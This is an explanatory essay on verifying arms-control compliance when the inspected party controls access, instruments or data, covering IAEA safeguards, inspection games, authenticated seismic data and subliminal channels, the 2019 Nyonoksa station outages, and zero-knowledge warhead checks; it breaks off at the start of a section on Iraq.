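# Verifying compliance with an agreement when the inspected party controls the site, the instruments or the data

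## What a host controls, and why that matters to an inspector

Verification means checking, with evidence, that a party to an agreement keeps its promises. In arms control, it usually takes place on the inspected party's territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, installs cameras in nuclear plants and fits them with seals that show any attempt to open them. The cameras belong to the IAEA and keep taking pictures when no inspector is there, but the plant's owner controls the building and can lock inspectors out.

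The host is the party on whose territory or equipment the checking takes place, and the monitor is the party or body that does the checking. Monitors rely on equipment because they have few people. The IAEA, for example, had a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals.

### Four kinds of control

A host may control four things that an inspector needs: site access, the instruments, the recorded data, and its own continuing consent to inspection. These are worth considering separately because a host can give up one and keep the rest.

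Access has limits even where a treaty grants it. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons accept inspection under a standard agreement, described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points". They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. The IAEA must consult the state before it looks beyond the agreed points, which it calls a special inspection.

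The host's staff work beside the instruments every day, unlike the monitor's. Someone could cover a lens, cut the power or feed a detector a false signal. The IAEA relies on tamper indication, which is physical or electronic evidence that somebody tried to get into the equipment or alter it, and on authentication, which is assurance that the data are genuine and come from that particular instrument. Both expose interference only after it happens, so they cannot stop a host that is willing to be caught from cutting the power.

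The host can also withhold the recordings of an instrument that works perfectly, as Iran did with camera recordings in 2021. Some IAEA systems send their data straight to the agency's offices, but only where the state permits it. Otherwise the recordings stay in the host's building until an inspector collects them.

Consent is the broadest of the four. The IAEA proposes each inspector to the state by name and can designate that person only if the state agrees. A host can also expel all the inspectors, and then the quality of the seals and encryption hardly matters.

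### Declarations, seals and satellites

Inspection normally starts from a declaration, the host's own statement of what it has and where. A state might declare 40 kilograms of plutonium in one store. The declaration's correctness depends on whether the store holds 40 kilograms, and its completeness depends on whether the host left anything out, such as a second store.

Completeness is much harder to check than correctness, in large part because the host controls access. A host that declares a store admits that there is something there to count. To look for an undeclared store, the monitor has to ask to enter places where the host says there is nothing to see. The IAEA concentrated on declared sites until nuclear material and activities were found at undeclared places in some states under full inspection. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness, and in 1997 its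 board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

A seal is a device that nobody can open or remove without leaving a trace, such as a numbered wire loop through the lid of a drum. Inspectors have to examine the drum and the way the loop is attached as well as the seal, since a thief might go in through the bottom. Seals and cameras help maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where an item has been since someone last measured it. If an inspector weighs the drum in March, seals it, and finds the seal intact in September, nobody needs to weigh it again. A broken seal does not prove theft, because a forklift could have broken it. The IAEA settles the question by remeasuring the material, which again depends on the host letting inspectors in.

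National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments, which need no permission from the host. A typical product is a satellite photograph of a new reactor building. They are the monitor's best protection against being refused access, although most of them can't observe what happens under a roof, and a host can camouflage what it does outdoors. The *Introduction* to *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that most of the later treaties therefore forbid both interference with these means and deliberate concealment from them. The monitor still depends to some extent on the host's restraint, even when it uses its own instruments.

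### How much detection deters

Suppose a breach gains the host g if nobody detects it and costs the host p if the monitor catches it, while compliance is worth zero. If d is the probability of detection, a breach is worth (1 − d)g − dp on average. The host does better to comply when that figure is below zero, which is the same as

d > g/(g + p).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition in slightly different notation. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If the host expects a penalty of only 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or 67%. The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. A 20% probability would not deter the host in the first example, and only the 90% probability would deter it in the second.

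Nobody can put real figures on the gain from a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The formula is still useful for seeing who can change each term. Inspectors can raise d, but the size of p is mostly up to governments.

It also assumes that the inspection happens. Say an inspection would find the breach half the time, and the host turns away three inspections in five without penalty. The monitor then detects the breach with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, which is below the 25% threshold even though the instruments haven't changed. A calculating host would refuse every time, unless deterred by the chance, c, that a refusal brings the same penalty as a proven breach. The host can choose whichever course is safer, so its chance of being penalized is the smaller of c and the inspection's detection rate. If c is 10%, better instruments that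 raise detection from 50% to 90% add no deterrence.

A host can benefit from refusing access even briefly. Breakout time is how long a host needs to achieve the forbidden result once it stops complying. It includes the time needed to turn nuclear material into finished weapon components, which the IAEA estimates for planning purposes at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A two-week dispute over access could therefore be decisive if the host has either metal, but would be a nuisance if it has only low-enriched uranium.

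The mathematical study of these contests began with arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) modelled a monitor with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed period or series of events. He was already worried that the host might tamper with the population of items from which the monitor draws its sample.

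Another advantage is that the host can count the visits. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution to Dresher's game. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the host wins 1 for an undetected breach and loses 1 if caught. If the monitor tosses a fair coin to pick the period, half the time it uses up its inspection in the first, and the host sees this and can cheat safely in the second. A host that waits for this chance can expect to win 1/2. The monitor does best to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for the second, which cuts the host's expected winnings to 1/3.

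In 1966 the game theorist Michael Maschler showed that a monitor does better if it announces its random inspection schedule and commits to carrying it out, an approach called inspector leadership. The host then does best to comply for as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus shows why the commitment matters when inspections can produce false alarms, which harm both sides. Without it, a monitor that expected compliance would prefer not to inspect, and a host that knew this would cheat. But a monitor can commit only to inspections it is able to make, so a host that can refuse entry partly controls the schedule.

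### Reading a refusal

The obvious answer is to treat every refusal as a breach. The trouble is that honest hosts refuse too.

If 100 of 1,000 hosts cheat, and cheats refuse an inspection 80% of the time while honest hosts refuse 20% of the time, then 80 cheats and 180 honest hosts will refuse. A refusal therefore roughly triples the probability that a host is cheating, from 10% to about 31%, but the host is still more likely to be honest. If honest hosts refuse 60% of the time, 540 of them will refuse alongside the same 80 cheats, and the probability that a refusing host is cheating is about 13%, barely above the original 10%. If honest hosts refuse only 5% of the time, that probability is 64%.

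How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends heavily on how often compliant hosts also refuse. Asking again may not help much, because a host with a legitimate secret has the same reason to refuse the second time. Inspectors faced this problem with Iraq's refusals after 1991.

Honest reasons for a host to limit inspection are easy to find. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a later chapter of the Stockholm study, quotes William Colby, a former head of the CIA, on whether Americans would welcome the on-site inspection they kept demanding. He doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. Almost any device that can check compliance also picks up other information that a rival can use.

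The IAEA's rules recognise that a state may refuse access for guilty or innocent reasons. The agency lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the methods a state might use to conceal a diversion of nuclear material, and it treats a denial of access to which it has a right as a possible anomaly, meaning a sign that something may be wrong. Yet under the Additional Protocol a state may ask for managed access, which lets inspectors do their work while the state protects commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. In some cases where the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means or at a neighbouring location. These arrangements remove some of the innocent reasons for refusing, so the refusals that remain are stronger evidence of concealment.

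A monitor can also ask for something it expects the other side to reject, in which case a refusal is almost no evidence of bad faith. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first round of strategic arms talks, wrote that President Nixon told the delegation to raise on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept this condition.

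### Inspection before disarmament, or after

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed from the start about whether international control or a ban on atomic weapons should come first. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, for the United States, proposed an international authority to take charge of every phase of atomic energy. The United States would yield its own control in stages, as the authority's system of control came into force. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed a convention that would prohibit the production and use of atomic weapons first and establish methods of enforcement later.

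According to SIPRI, the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without assured control, while the Soviets thought inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage. In the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin complained that the two sides were arguing over whether to preserve a bearskin in a refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still alive in the woods. An American could fairly reply that it made no sense to disarm before anyone knew whether compliance could be assured.

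The fear of espionage was more than a pretext. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over their territory. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights might have reassured them. But the United States also had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and chiefly lacked accurate information about targets, which the flights would have supplied. An entirely honest host could therefore have refused the proposal, as the Soviet Union did.

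In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed to settle the question of inspectors' access. In June, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, the Soviet side feared that Washington wanted to turn attention from complete disarmament to isolated measures involving control over armaments. The department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records that in September the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin still accepted all but one sentence of an American draft. The joint statement, held in the United Nations archives, promised inspectors "unrestricted access without veto to all places" as necessary for effective verification.

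The agreement covered less than it appeared to. John McCloy, the American negotiator, at once told Zorin that verification must cover the forces each side kept as well as those it gave up. Zorin answered that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but was resolutely opposed to control over armaments. This is the problem of completeness again. Inspectors can confirm a declared reduction by watching a crew cut up a hundred bombers, but to know how many remain, they have to look at the part of the arsenal that the host means to keep and has most reason to hide.

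Both the United States and the Soviet Union proposed intrusive monitoring. In a historical tally that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American proposals included it, as did 6 of 9 Soviet ones. Some of these proposals on each side were made for show.

### Three remedies

Governments have tried to reduce the host's control in three main ways. Baruch's 1946 plan, which called for an international authority and successive stages, already contained elements of each.

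Third-party custody means placing the disputed material, money or data with someone who is neither host nor monitor, such as a country that agrees to store another's enriched uranium. It is meant to guard against the host withdrawing its consent. A host that expels its inspectors keeps everything in its own buildings, but it cannot easily take back what a third party holds. In the deterrence condition, custody is supposed to reduce g, the gain from a breach.

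A neutral intermediary is a state or organisation that inspects, mediates or certifies for parties that do not trust each other. Its purpose is to answer the objection that inspectors will spy for the other side. A host that would never let a rival's officers into a weapons plant might admit inspectors from an international body if it believes that what they see will not reach the rival. Fewer honest hosts would then have reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

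Staged delivery splits an exchange into steps so that neither side has gained much more than the other if one stops. It addresses the problem of who goes first, which arose when Ukraine and North Korea were to disarm in return for fuel and other benefits. The remaining deliveries give the host a reason to keep consenting to inspection, and the other side can withhold them without winning a vote for sanctions or sending in troops.

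## Test-ban seismometers and warhead detectors: instruments both sides must trust

Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the waves from an underground nuclear explosion, much as they record an earthquake. Small explosions are easier to detect from nearby, so Americans planning for a ban on all nuclear tests wanted unattended seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. The United States would be the monitor, but the Soviet Union, as host, would control the ground around each station and the lines leading out of it.

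Test-ban seismometers were easier to protect than their readings. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a steel tube of sensors in a drill hole filled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig the tube out would shake the seismometers, which would record the attempt. But once the readings, about 100 million bits a day, left the borehole, a host country that had just set off a bomb could replace them with a recording of a quiet day.

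Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem from the early 1970s to the late 1980s as a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Messages the host can read but not write

Encrypting every message would have kept the Soviet Union, as host, from forging reports, but the Soviets would have had to let American equipment send reports from their territory that they couldn't read. The system had to let them read every message without letting them forge one that the Americans would accept. Simmons writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that this was apparently the first application to require authentication without secrecy.

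In 1972 he and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted and add an authenticator, a short string of bits computed from the whole message with a secret key. If anyone changed a reading, the string would no longer match the message. The Americans held the same key, so they could repeat the computation and reject any altered message.

A forger without the key has to guess the authenticator. Simmons (1986) explains in *The Practice of Authentication* that an authenticator of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 18 billion billion for 64.

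These odds assume that the forger guesses blindly, but a government could attack the key instead. The standard American cipher of the period had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 million billion possibilities. With enough computing power, someone who had seen one genuine message could try every key until one fitted, and then forge at will. Simmons calculated that no scheme with that many keys can push the chance of a successful forgery below 1/2²⁸, or about four in a billion, against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The practical system looked far safer only because nobody could carry out the search. In 1998 a purpose-built machine did so in 56 hours, though modern keys are much longer.

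The host's complaint was that it could read the seismic data but not the authenticator, so the 64-bit string attached to every message might be a genuine check or might carry secret intelligence. Under the 1972 design, the Americans would hand over the key afterwards so that the Soviets could recompute the string and see whether it matched what the station had sent. To slip a secret message past this check, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned the real data into the string they wanted. A Soviet forger would face the same hard problem, so both sides had the same reason to trust the system.

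The host still had to wait for the key, because a host that had it in advance could forge messages. Simmons shortened the wait by giving each short block of data its own key and releasing that key after roughly the time a signal takes to go to a satellite and back.

Public-key cryptography, which researchers first described openly a few years later, removed the wait. It uses a pair of keys, one for writing messages and one for reading them, and nobody can feasibly work out the writing key from the reading key. The station would hold the writing key in a memory that erased itself if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets and any interested third party would have the reading key. They could even hold each message in a buffer until they had decoded it and seen that it contained only seismic data. Each message would also carry the station number, date, time and a serial number. A made-up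 message would decode to gibberish without these details, so the Americans would reject it.

### Proving a violation to outsiders

If such a station recorded an explosion and the United States took the record to the United Nations, the Soviet Union could reply that the Americans had forged it. The Americans had the writing key, or could have kept a copy, so they could not prove the record was genuine.

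Who must trust the evidence depends on what the monitor plans to do with it. The United States only had to convince itself when it resumed atmospheric tests in 1962, after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium the year before. A monitor that wants sanctions or a vote has to convince other governments that may be looking for a reason to stay out of the dispute.

Simmons first considered building a single key from secret contributions by the host, the monitor and an outside arbiter, but gave this up because of practical difficulties over trust in the equipment. He eventually chose to chain several authentication systems together, and published the full solution in 1988 in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party builds its own box and loads it with a writing key that nobody else knows. The seismic data pass through the host's box, then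 the monitor's, then the arbiter's, and each box adds a layer of authentication. All the parties share all the reading keys, so everyone can decode every layer at any time and none of the data is secret.

A forger now needs every writing key. The host can still try to disown an incriminating record by publishing its own key and claiming that anybody could have written the message, but the other two layers still authenticate the record. If the host and the arbiter conspire, they can't deceive the monitor, because they can't forge its layer. At worst for the monitor, they can make a genuine record look doubtful, so that it knows the truth but can't prove it. Under the simpler scheme, the monitor would always have been in that position. Proposals for AI data centres have since applied the same idea to network taps, devices on data cables that copy or fingerprint the traffic.

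Simmons called this a complete technical solution, and it was, given his assumptions that the sensors work and that cheating can happen only in the data. Authentication proves that a reading came from a particular seismometer, but it can't rule out that the host muffled an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

### Ten hidden bits

The host had more reason to fear hidden messages than the designers had thought. Simmons discovered this while looking at a different plan, in which the United States was the host.

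In Anderson's retelling, the United States planned to scatter 100 missiles among 1,000 silos and keep moving them in giant trucks, built so that no observer could tell a loaded truck from an empty one. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the plan to 1978. A Soviet first strike would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos. The Soviet Union needed to know that there were no more than 100 missiles, so each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package that reported a single bit, "missile" or "no missile", with a digital signature that the Americans could not forge. The Soviets would count the "missile" reports without learning which silos they came from.

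Simmons noticed that the signature could carry a hidden message, and he called this a subliminal channel. In many schemes a given message has more than one valid signature, and whoever builds the signing device can choose among them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives the simplest case. The device secretly holds two writing keys, and the same reading key correctly decodes messages written with either. The device uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decodes the message, finds what it expected and lets it through.

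In the early versions, the hidden bits reduced security. If a device with a 16-bit authenticator used 10 of the bits for a hidden message, only 6 were left to stop forgery, and a forger's chance rose from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64. Some later signature schemes made it easier for a spy to hide a message. Each signed message was about three times as long as its open content, and Simmons showed that a hidden message could fill the one third that served no purpose.

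The silo plan needed far less capacity than that. Ten bits can take 1,024 values, enough to number every silo. Anderson illustrates the trick with the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later method that draws a fresh random number for each signature. A dishonest device could keep drawing until ten agreed bits of the signature matched the silo's number. This would take about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can make quickly. Identifying the silos of all 100 missiles would take 1,000 hidden bits, about as many as in 125 typed characters. With that list, a Soviet planner would have had 100 silos to target instead of 1,000.

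The United States never used the system. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the cost, not to his discovery, and the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. The article also reports a reader's suspicion that the missile was the larger MX rather than the Minuteman that Simmons names, though the arithmetic is the same for either.

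As a defence for the host, Anderson recommends a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device can't hide information in its choice of signature. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, describes a scheme in which the monitor tests each message by exchanging random challenges and answers with the station, and the host multiplies the station's numbers by random numbers of its own as they pass through. This scrambles any pattern the station had hidden in the numbers, but the monitor's test still works. The scheme works even if the host is dishonest, as long as the host doesn't help the monitor spy on it, and it is safe to assume that it won't.

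A station could still signal a single bit by breaking off the exchange, though the host would notice. It could also signal by sending its messages slightly early or late, and Desmedt relied on a separate technique of Simmons's to stop that.

### Stations that the host can switch off

The first American seismometers near the main Soviet test site were installed under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, rather than under a treaty. The agreement, made in May 1986, provided for stations near the two countries' principal test sites. That July, American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site, and two more stations in the region followed. With the group acting as an unofficial neutral intermediary, the Soviet Union could admit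 American scientists without admitting the American government, which opposed a test ban at the time.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to record. When it resumed in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch their instruments off during its tests. The stations still showed how well the region's hard rock carries seismic waves, which helps distant stations estimate the size of an explosion. They also weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow such instruments on its soil. But they did not monitor the tests themselves, and no signature scheme could have changed this, because the Soviet Union did not permit the recording.

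The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gave such stations an official basis. It is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged that the treaty was not on track to enter into force. Its on-site inspections are therefore unavailable, but the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs most of the monitoring network.

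*Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) describes the full planned network of 321 stations: 170 seismic, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. Each host country operates the stations on its territory. The CTBTO collects the data and lists around 100 events a day that may deserve a closer look, but it leaves governments to judge compliance.

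Simmons's concerns also applied to this network. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key methods for a treaty with many members, and the stations sign their data at the source. In a later design by Sandia National Laboratories (2019), the sensor also numbers every message and destroys its key if anyone tampers with the casing. If the host lets most messages through but drops an awkward one, the monitor can tell from the missing number that a message is gone, but not what it contained.

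This is roughly what happened in August 2019. On 8 August an explosion at a military site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear agency and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Outside experts concluded that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had probably failed. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reported that the CTBTO's nearest air-sampling stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. A CTBTO simulation showed the plume reaching Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. Two more stations, Zalesovo in Siberia and Bilibino in the far east, stopped transmitting on 13 August, according to notes published by the University of Vienna (2019). The CTBTO later named Peledui as a fifth station that had stopped transmitting.

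Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems. But Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that Russia's Defence Ministry, which runs the stations, had also carried out the missile test. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, then said handing over the data was "completely voluntary", as DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) reported. Russia had ratified the treaty (it withdrew its ratification in 2023), but the treaty was not in force.

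Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely (Pollack, 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*). As a rough estimate, if each of the seven such stations working in Russia had a 5% chance of being down in a given week, independently of the others, the chance of at least five being down together would be about six in a million.

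That rules out separate breakdowns, but not the official explanation of a network problem, since a fault in a shared network can take down several stations at once. Bilibino is also far from the plume, so silencing it would have hidden little. But the stations stopped sending data on different days, the first two just as the plume was due. Deliberate withholding seems more likely, though the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

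The Russian stations at Peledui and Bilibino were soon back online and, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline*, began sending their backlog of data. Signatures help here because a signed reading is equally good evidence if it arrives late, but the host decides whether it arrives at all.

Overlap between stations limits what a host can gain by withholding data. Suppose five stations outside the host's borders each have an independent 40% chance of detecting an explosion. The chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, even if the host withholds data from all its own stations. The network detected North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009 although North Korea had not signed the treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, another specialist at the Middlebury Institute, said after Nyonoksa that the network was too dense for one country to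 hide an event by withholding data.

His argument was stronger for nuclear tests than for this accident. A nuclear test shakes the whole planet slightly, while the Nyonoksa explosion released a modest radioactive cloud that, according to the CTBTO's simulation, would have travelled almost entirely over Russia, so foreign stations were poorly placed to sample it. The best confirmation came from Russia's own weather service, which published a list of isotopes found in Severodvinsk that only nuclear fission could explain. The missing data might have revealed more about the engine, since the proportions of isotopes indicate what kind of reactor produced them. Their absence may therefore have protected some design information, but it also made Russia look guilty.

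### When the reading itself is secret

The Soviet Union could safely read everything that a seismometer recorded, but the readings from a warhead detector are themselves sensitive. A treaty that limits warheads, or requires their destruction, needs some way to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a warhead. A good radiation detector could do this, but its readings would also reveal what the warhead contains, how much of it, and something of how the parts are arranged. No nuclear state will show that to a rival, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to build them.

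In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron start from the fact that both sides must trust the same measuring system. The host wants certification, assurance that the instrument will not reveal secrets. The monitor wants authentication of both the instrument and its data. Measures that satisfy one side tend to worry the other. If the host builds the detector, the monitor will wonder whether it always shows a pass, and if the monitor builds it, the host will wonder whether it contains a hidden memory or transmitter. Once a detector has measured a real warhead, the host won't let it leave the building, so the monitor can't take it apart afterwards to check whether it was rigged.

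The usual compromise is an information barrier, a device that makes the sensitive measurement inside a sealed enclosure and shows the inspectors only a yes or no, typically as a green or red light. This largely reassures the host, but the inspectors must then rely on a result that the host may have rigged.

Random selection is a simple way to guard against rigged devices. The host supplies ten detectors that are supposed to be identical. The monitor picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one detector, there is a 10% chance that the monitor will use it for the measurement and so not dismantle it. If the host has rigged more than one, the monitor will always have a rigged detector to dismantle. With n detectors, the host's chance of cheating undetected is therefore at most 1 in n, provided that the monitor's engineers can recognise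 a rigged detector.

That proviso matters because a small change to a chip or a few lines of software is hard to find. Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California are working on this problem. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* includes a January 2026 paper on differential fuzz testing of gamma-ray detectors. The method feeds many varied inputs to two detectors that should behave alike and looks for differences in their outputs.

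A host may also want to review the data before the monitor gets them. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that readings come from genuine sensors, signs them and passes them to the host. The host can black out whatever it considers sensitive before forwarding the data, and the monitor can still confirm that the rest is authentic. The monitor must then decide how to interpret the blacked-out parts, as it would a refusal, though on a smaller scale.

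### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway exercises

The most serious official attempt to use information barriers began in September 1996. The United States, Russia and the IAEA set out to let the agency, as a neutral intermediary, verify plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Much of the material would still be in the form of weapon parts when inspected, and many IAEA inspectors came from countries without nuclear weapons, so they could not be allowed to learn anything about weapon design.

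The experts settled on checking a few attributes of each container. For plutonium, the instrument would test whether any was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The inspectors would see only a pass or a fail for each test.

By September 2002 the three parties had produced prototype equipment and a model agreement. They declared the work finished, but neither government brought the agreement into force. The technical results were respectable, but checking attributes is a fairly weak test. A container of weapons-grade plutonium passes whether it holds part of a warhead or a plain lump of metal. The test is good enough for a store of surplus material, but it would not prove that a country had dismantled a particular weapon.

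Britain and Norway began studying how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear warheads in 2007. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009 they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts, from an imaginary nuclear-armed state, and Britons playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, through a simulated dismantlement, and used seals, photographs and radiation measurements to preserve continuity of knowledge. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, concentrated on managed access to sensitive buildings. The two countries also designed an information barrier together, reasoning that each would trust the device more easily if it had helped choose every part.

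Because the exercises used cobalt, nobody risked revealing a real secret. They tested the procedures well, but hardly tested whether the parties would go ahead with an inspection when real secrets were at risk. They did show that a country without nuclear weapons can take a useful part in such inspections, which matters if the rest of the world is to believe what the nuclear powers report about each other.

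### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier hides the secret after the instrument has measured it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the instrument never records the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The host claims that an object presented for inspection is identical to a reference warhead, or template. A machine fires high-energy neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors on the far side. Fewer neutrons get through where the object is dense, so the counts form a crude picture of its inside, which the host can't allow the monitor to see. The host therefore secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

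Suppose that 200 neutrons should reach the detector behind a dense part of the template and 700 should reach the detector behind a light part. The host preloads the first detector with 800 counts and the second with 300. If the object matches the template, every detector finishes at about 1,000, and the monitor sees a uniform field with no image of the object. If the host has replaced the dense part with something lighter, so that 350 neutrons get through, the first detector finishes at 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 150 is nearly five times the normal scatter and very unlikely to be chance.

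The random variation in the totals could itself leak information if the host used exact preloads. With a preload of exactly 800, the total would vary by only about 14, because only the 200 neutrons that came through the object would vary. The other detector's total would vary by about 26. A monitor that repeated the measurement often enough could work out the picture from these variations. The preloads must therefore also vary at random, by just enough that every total varies by about 32.

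A dishonest host might load the detectors with the negative of a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of preloaded detectors, and the monitor randomly chooses which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under inspection. If both sets match the template, the monitor detects the fake. If one set matches the fake, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection, because the monitor must put that set behind the fake. Ten rounds reduce the host's chance of success to 1 in 1,024.

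The 2014 study relied on computer simulation. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico reported a laboratory test in Princeton. They fired neutrons of 14 million electronvolts through arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors had no electronics that anyone could tamper with. Each was a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck. The experimenters could preload a detector by exposing it to neutrons beforehand. The test distinguished matching arrangements from different ones without revealing how the cubes were laid out. It proved the principle only on small, simple objects, not on a real warhead in its container.

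A group at Sandia took a different approach to the same problem. R&D World describes a detector that views two objects from opposite sides, so that one contributes an image and the other its negative. If the objects are identical, the image and negative cancel and the count rate stays constant. The instrument stores only statistical noise, so the monitor could in theory watch the data live and perhaps even run the measurement.

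Both methods show only that two objects are the same, so a fake warhead would pass if the template were an identical fake. The monitor therefore needs more than the host's word to be confident that the template is a real warhead. The most promising solution is for the monitor to choose a missile at random from those on active duty and take the template from it, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on the missiles it relies on for deterrence. The inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody swapped or altered the template for as long as the treaty lasted, while it was stored in the host's own facilities.

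### Why no treaty uses them

No treaty has required inspectors to prove that an object is a nuclear warhead. The agreements between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and the warheads loaded on them, which are easier to count. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, inspectors could choose a missile and count the covered objects on its front end. They used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not radioactive, a test that reveals no design secrets if the declaration is true.

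A treaty covering warheads in storage would need the harder kind of proof, and neither government has wanted such a treaty enough to accept the risks. Each would have to certify that an instrument placed beside its most secret objects leaks nothing, when its rival would have a strong incentive to find a leak. Simmons's subliminal channel is a fair reason for caution, since several groups of experts had approved the silo plan before he examined it. Better instruments would reduce this reluctance somewhat, but the workable prototypes that the Trilateral Initiative had in 2002 were not enough to overcome it.

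Even the simpler inspections have now ended. The United States and Russia suspended New START's visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. That left the two countries with their national technical means and a 1988 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to check.

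## Iraq, 1991–2003: obstructed inspectors and destruction nobody witnessed

Washington and Moscow could each turn down an inspection they disliked because neither could impose terms on the other, but Iraq in 1991 had no such freedom. An American-led coalition had just driven its army out of Kuwait, and on 3 April *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the plants that made them, and inspectors had to supervise the destruction. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The IAEA did the same for nuclear weapons and took custody of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material.

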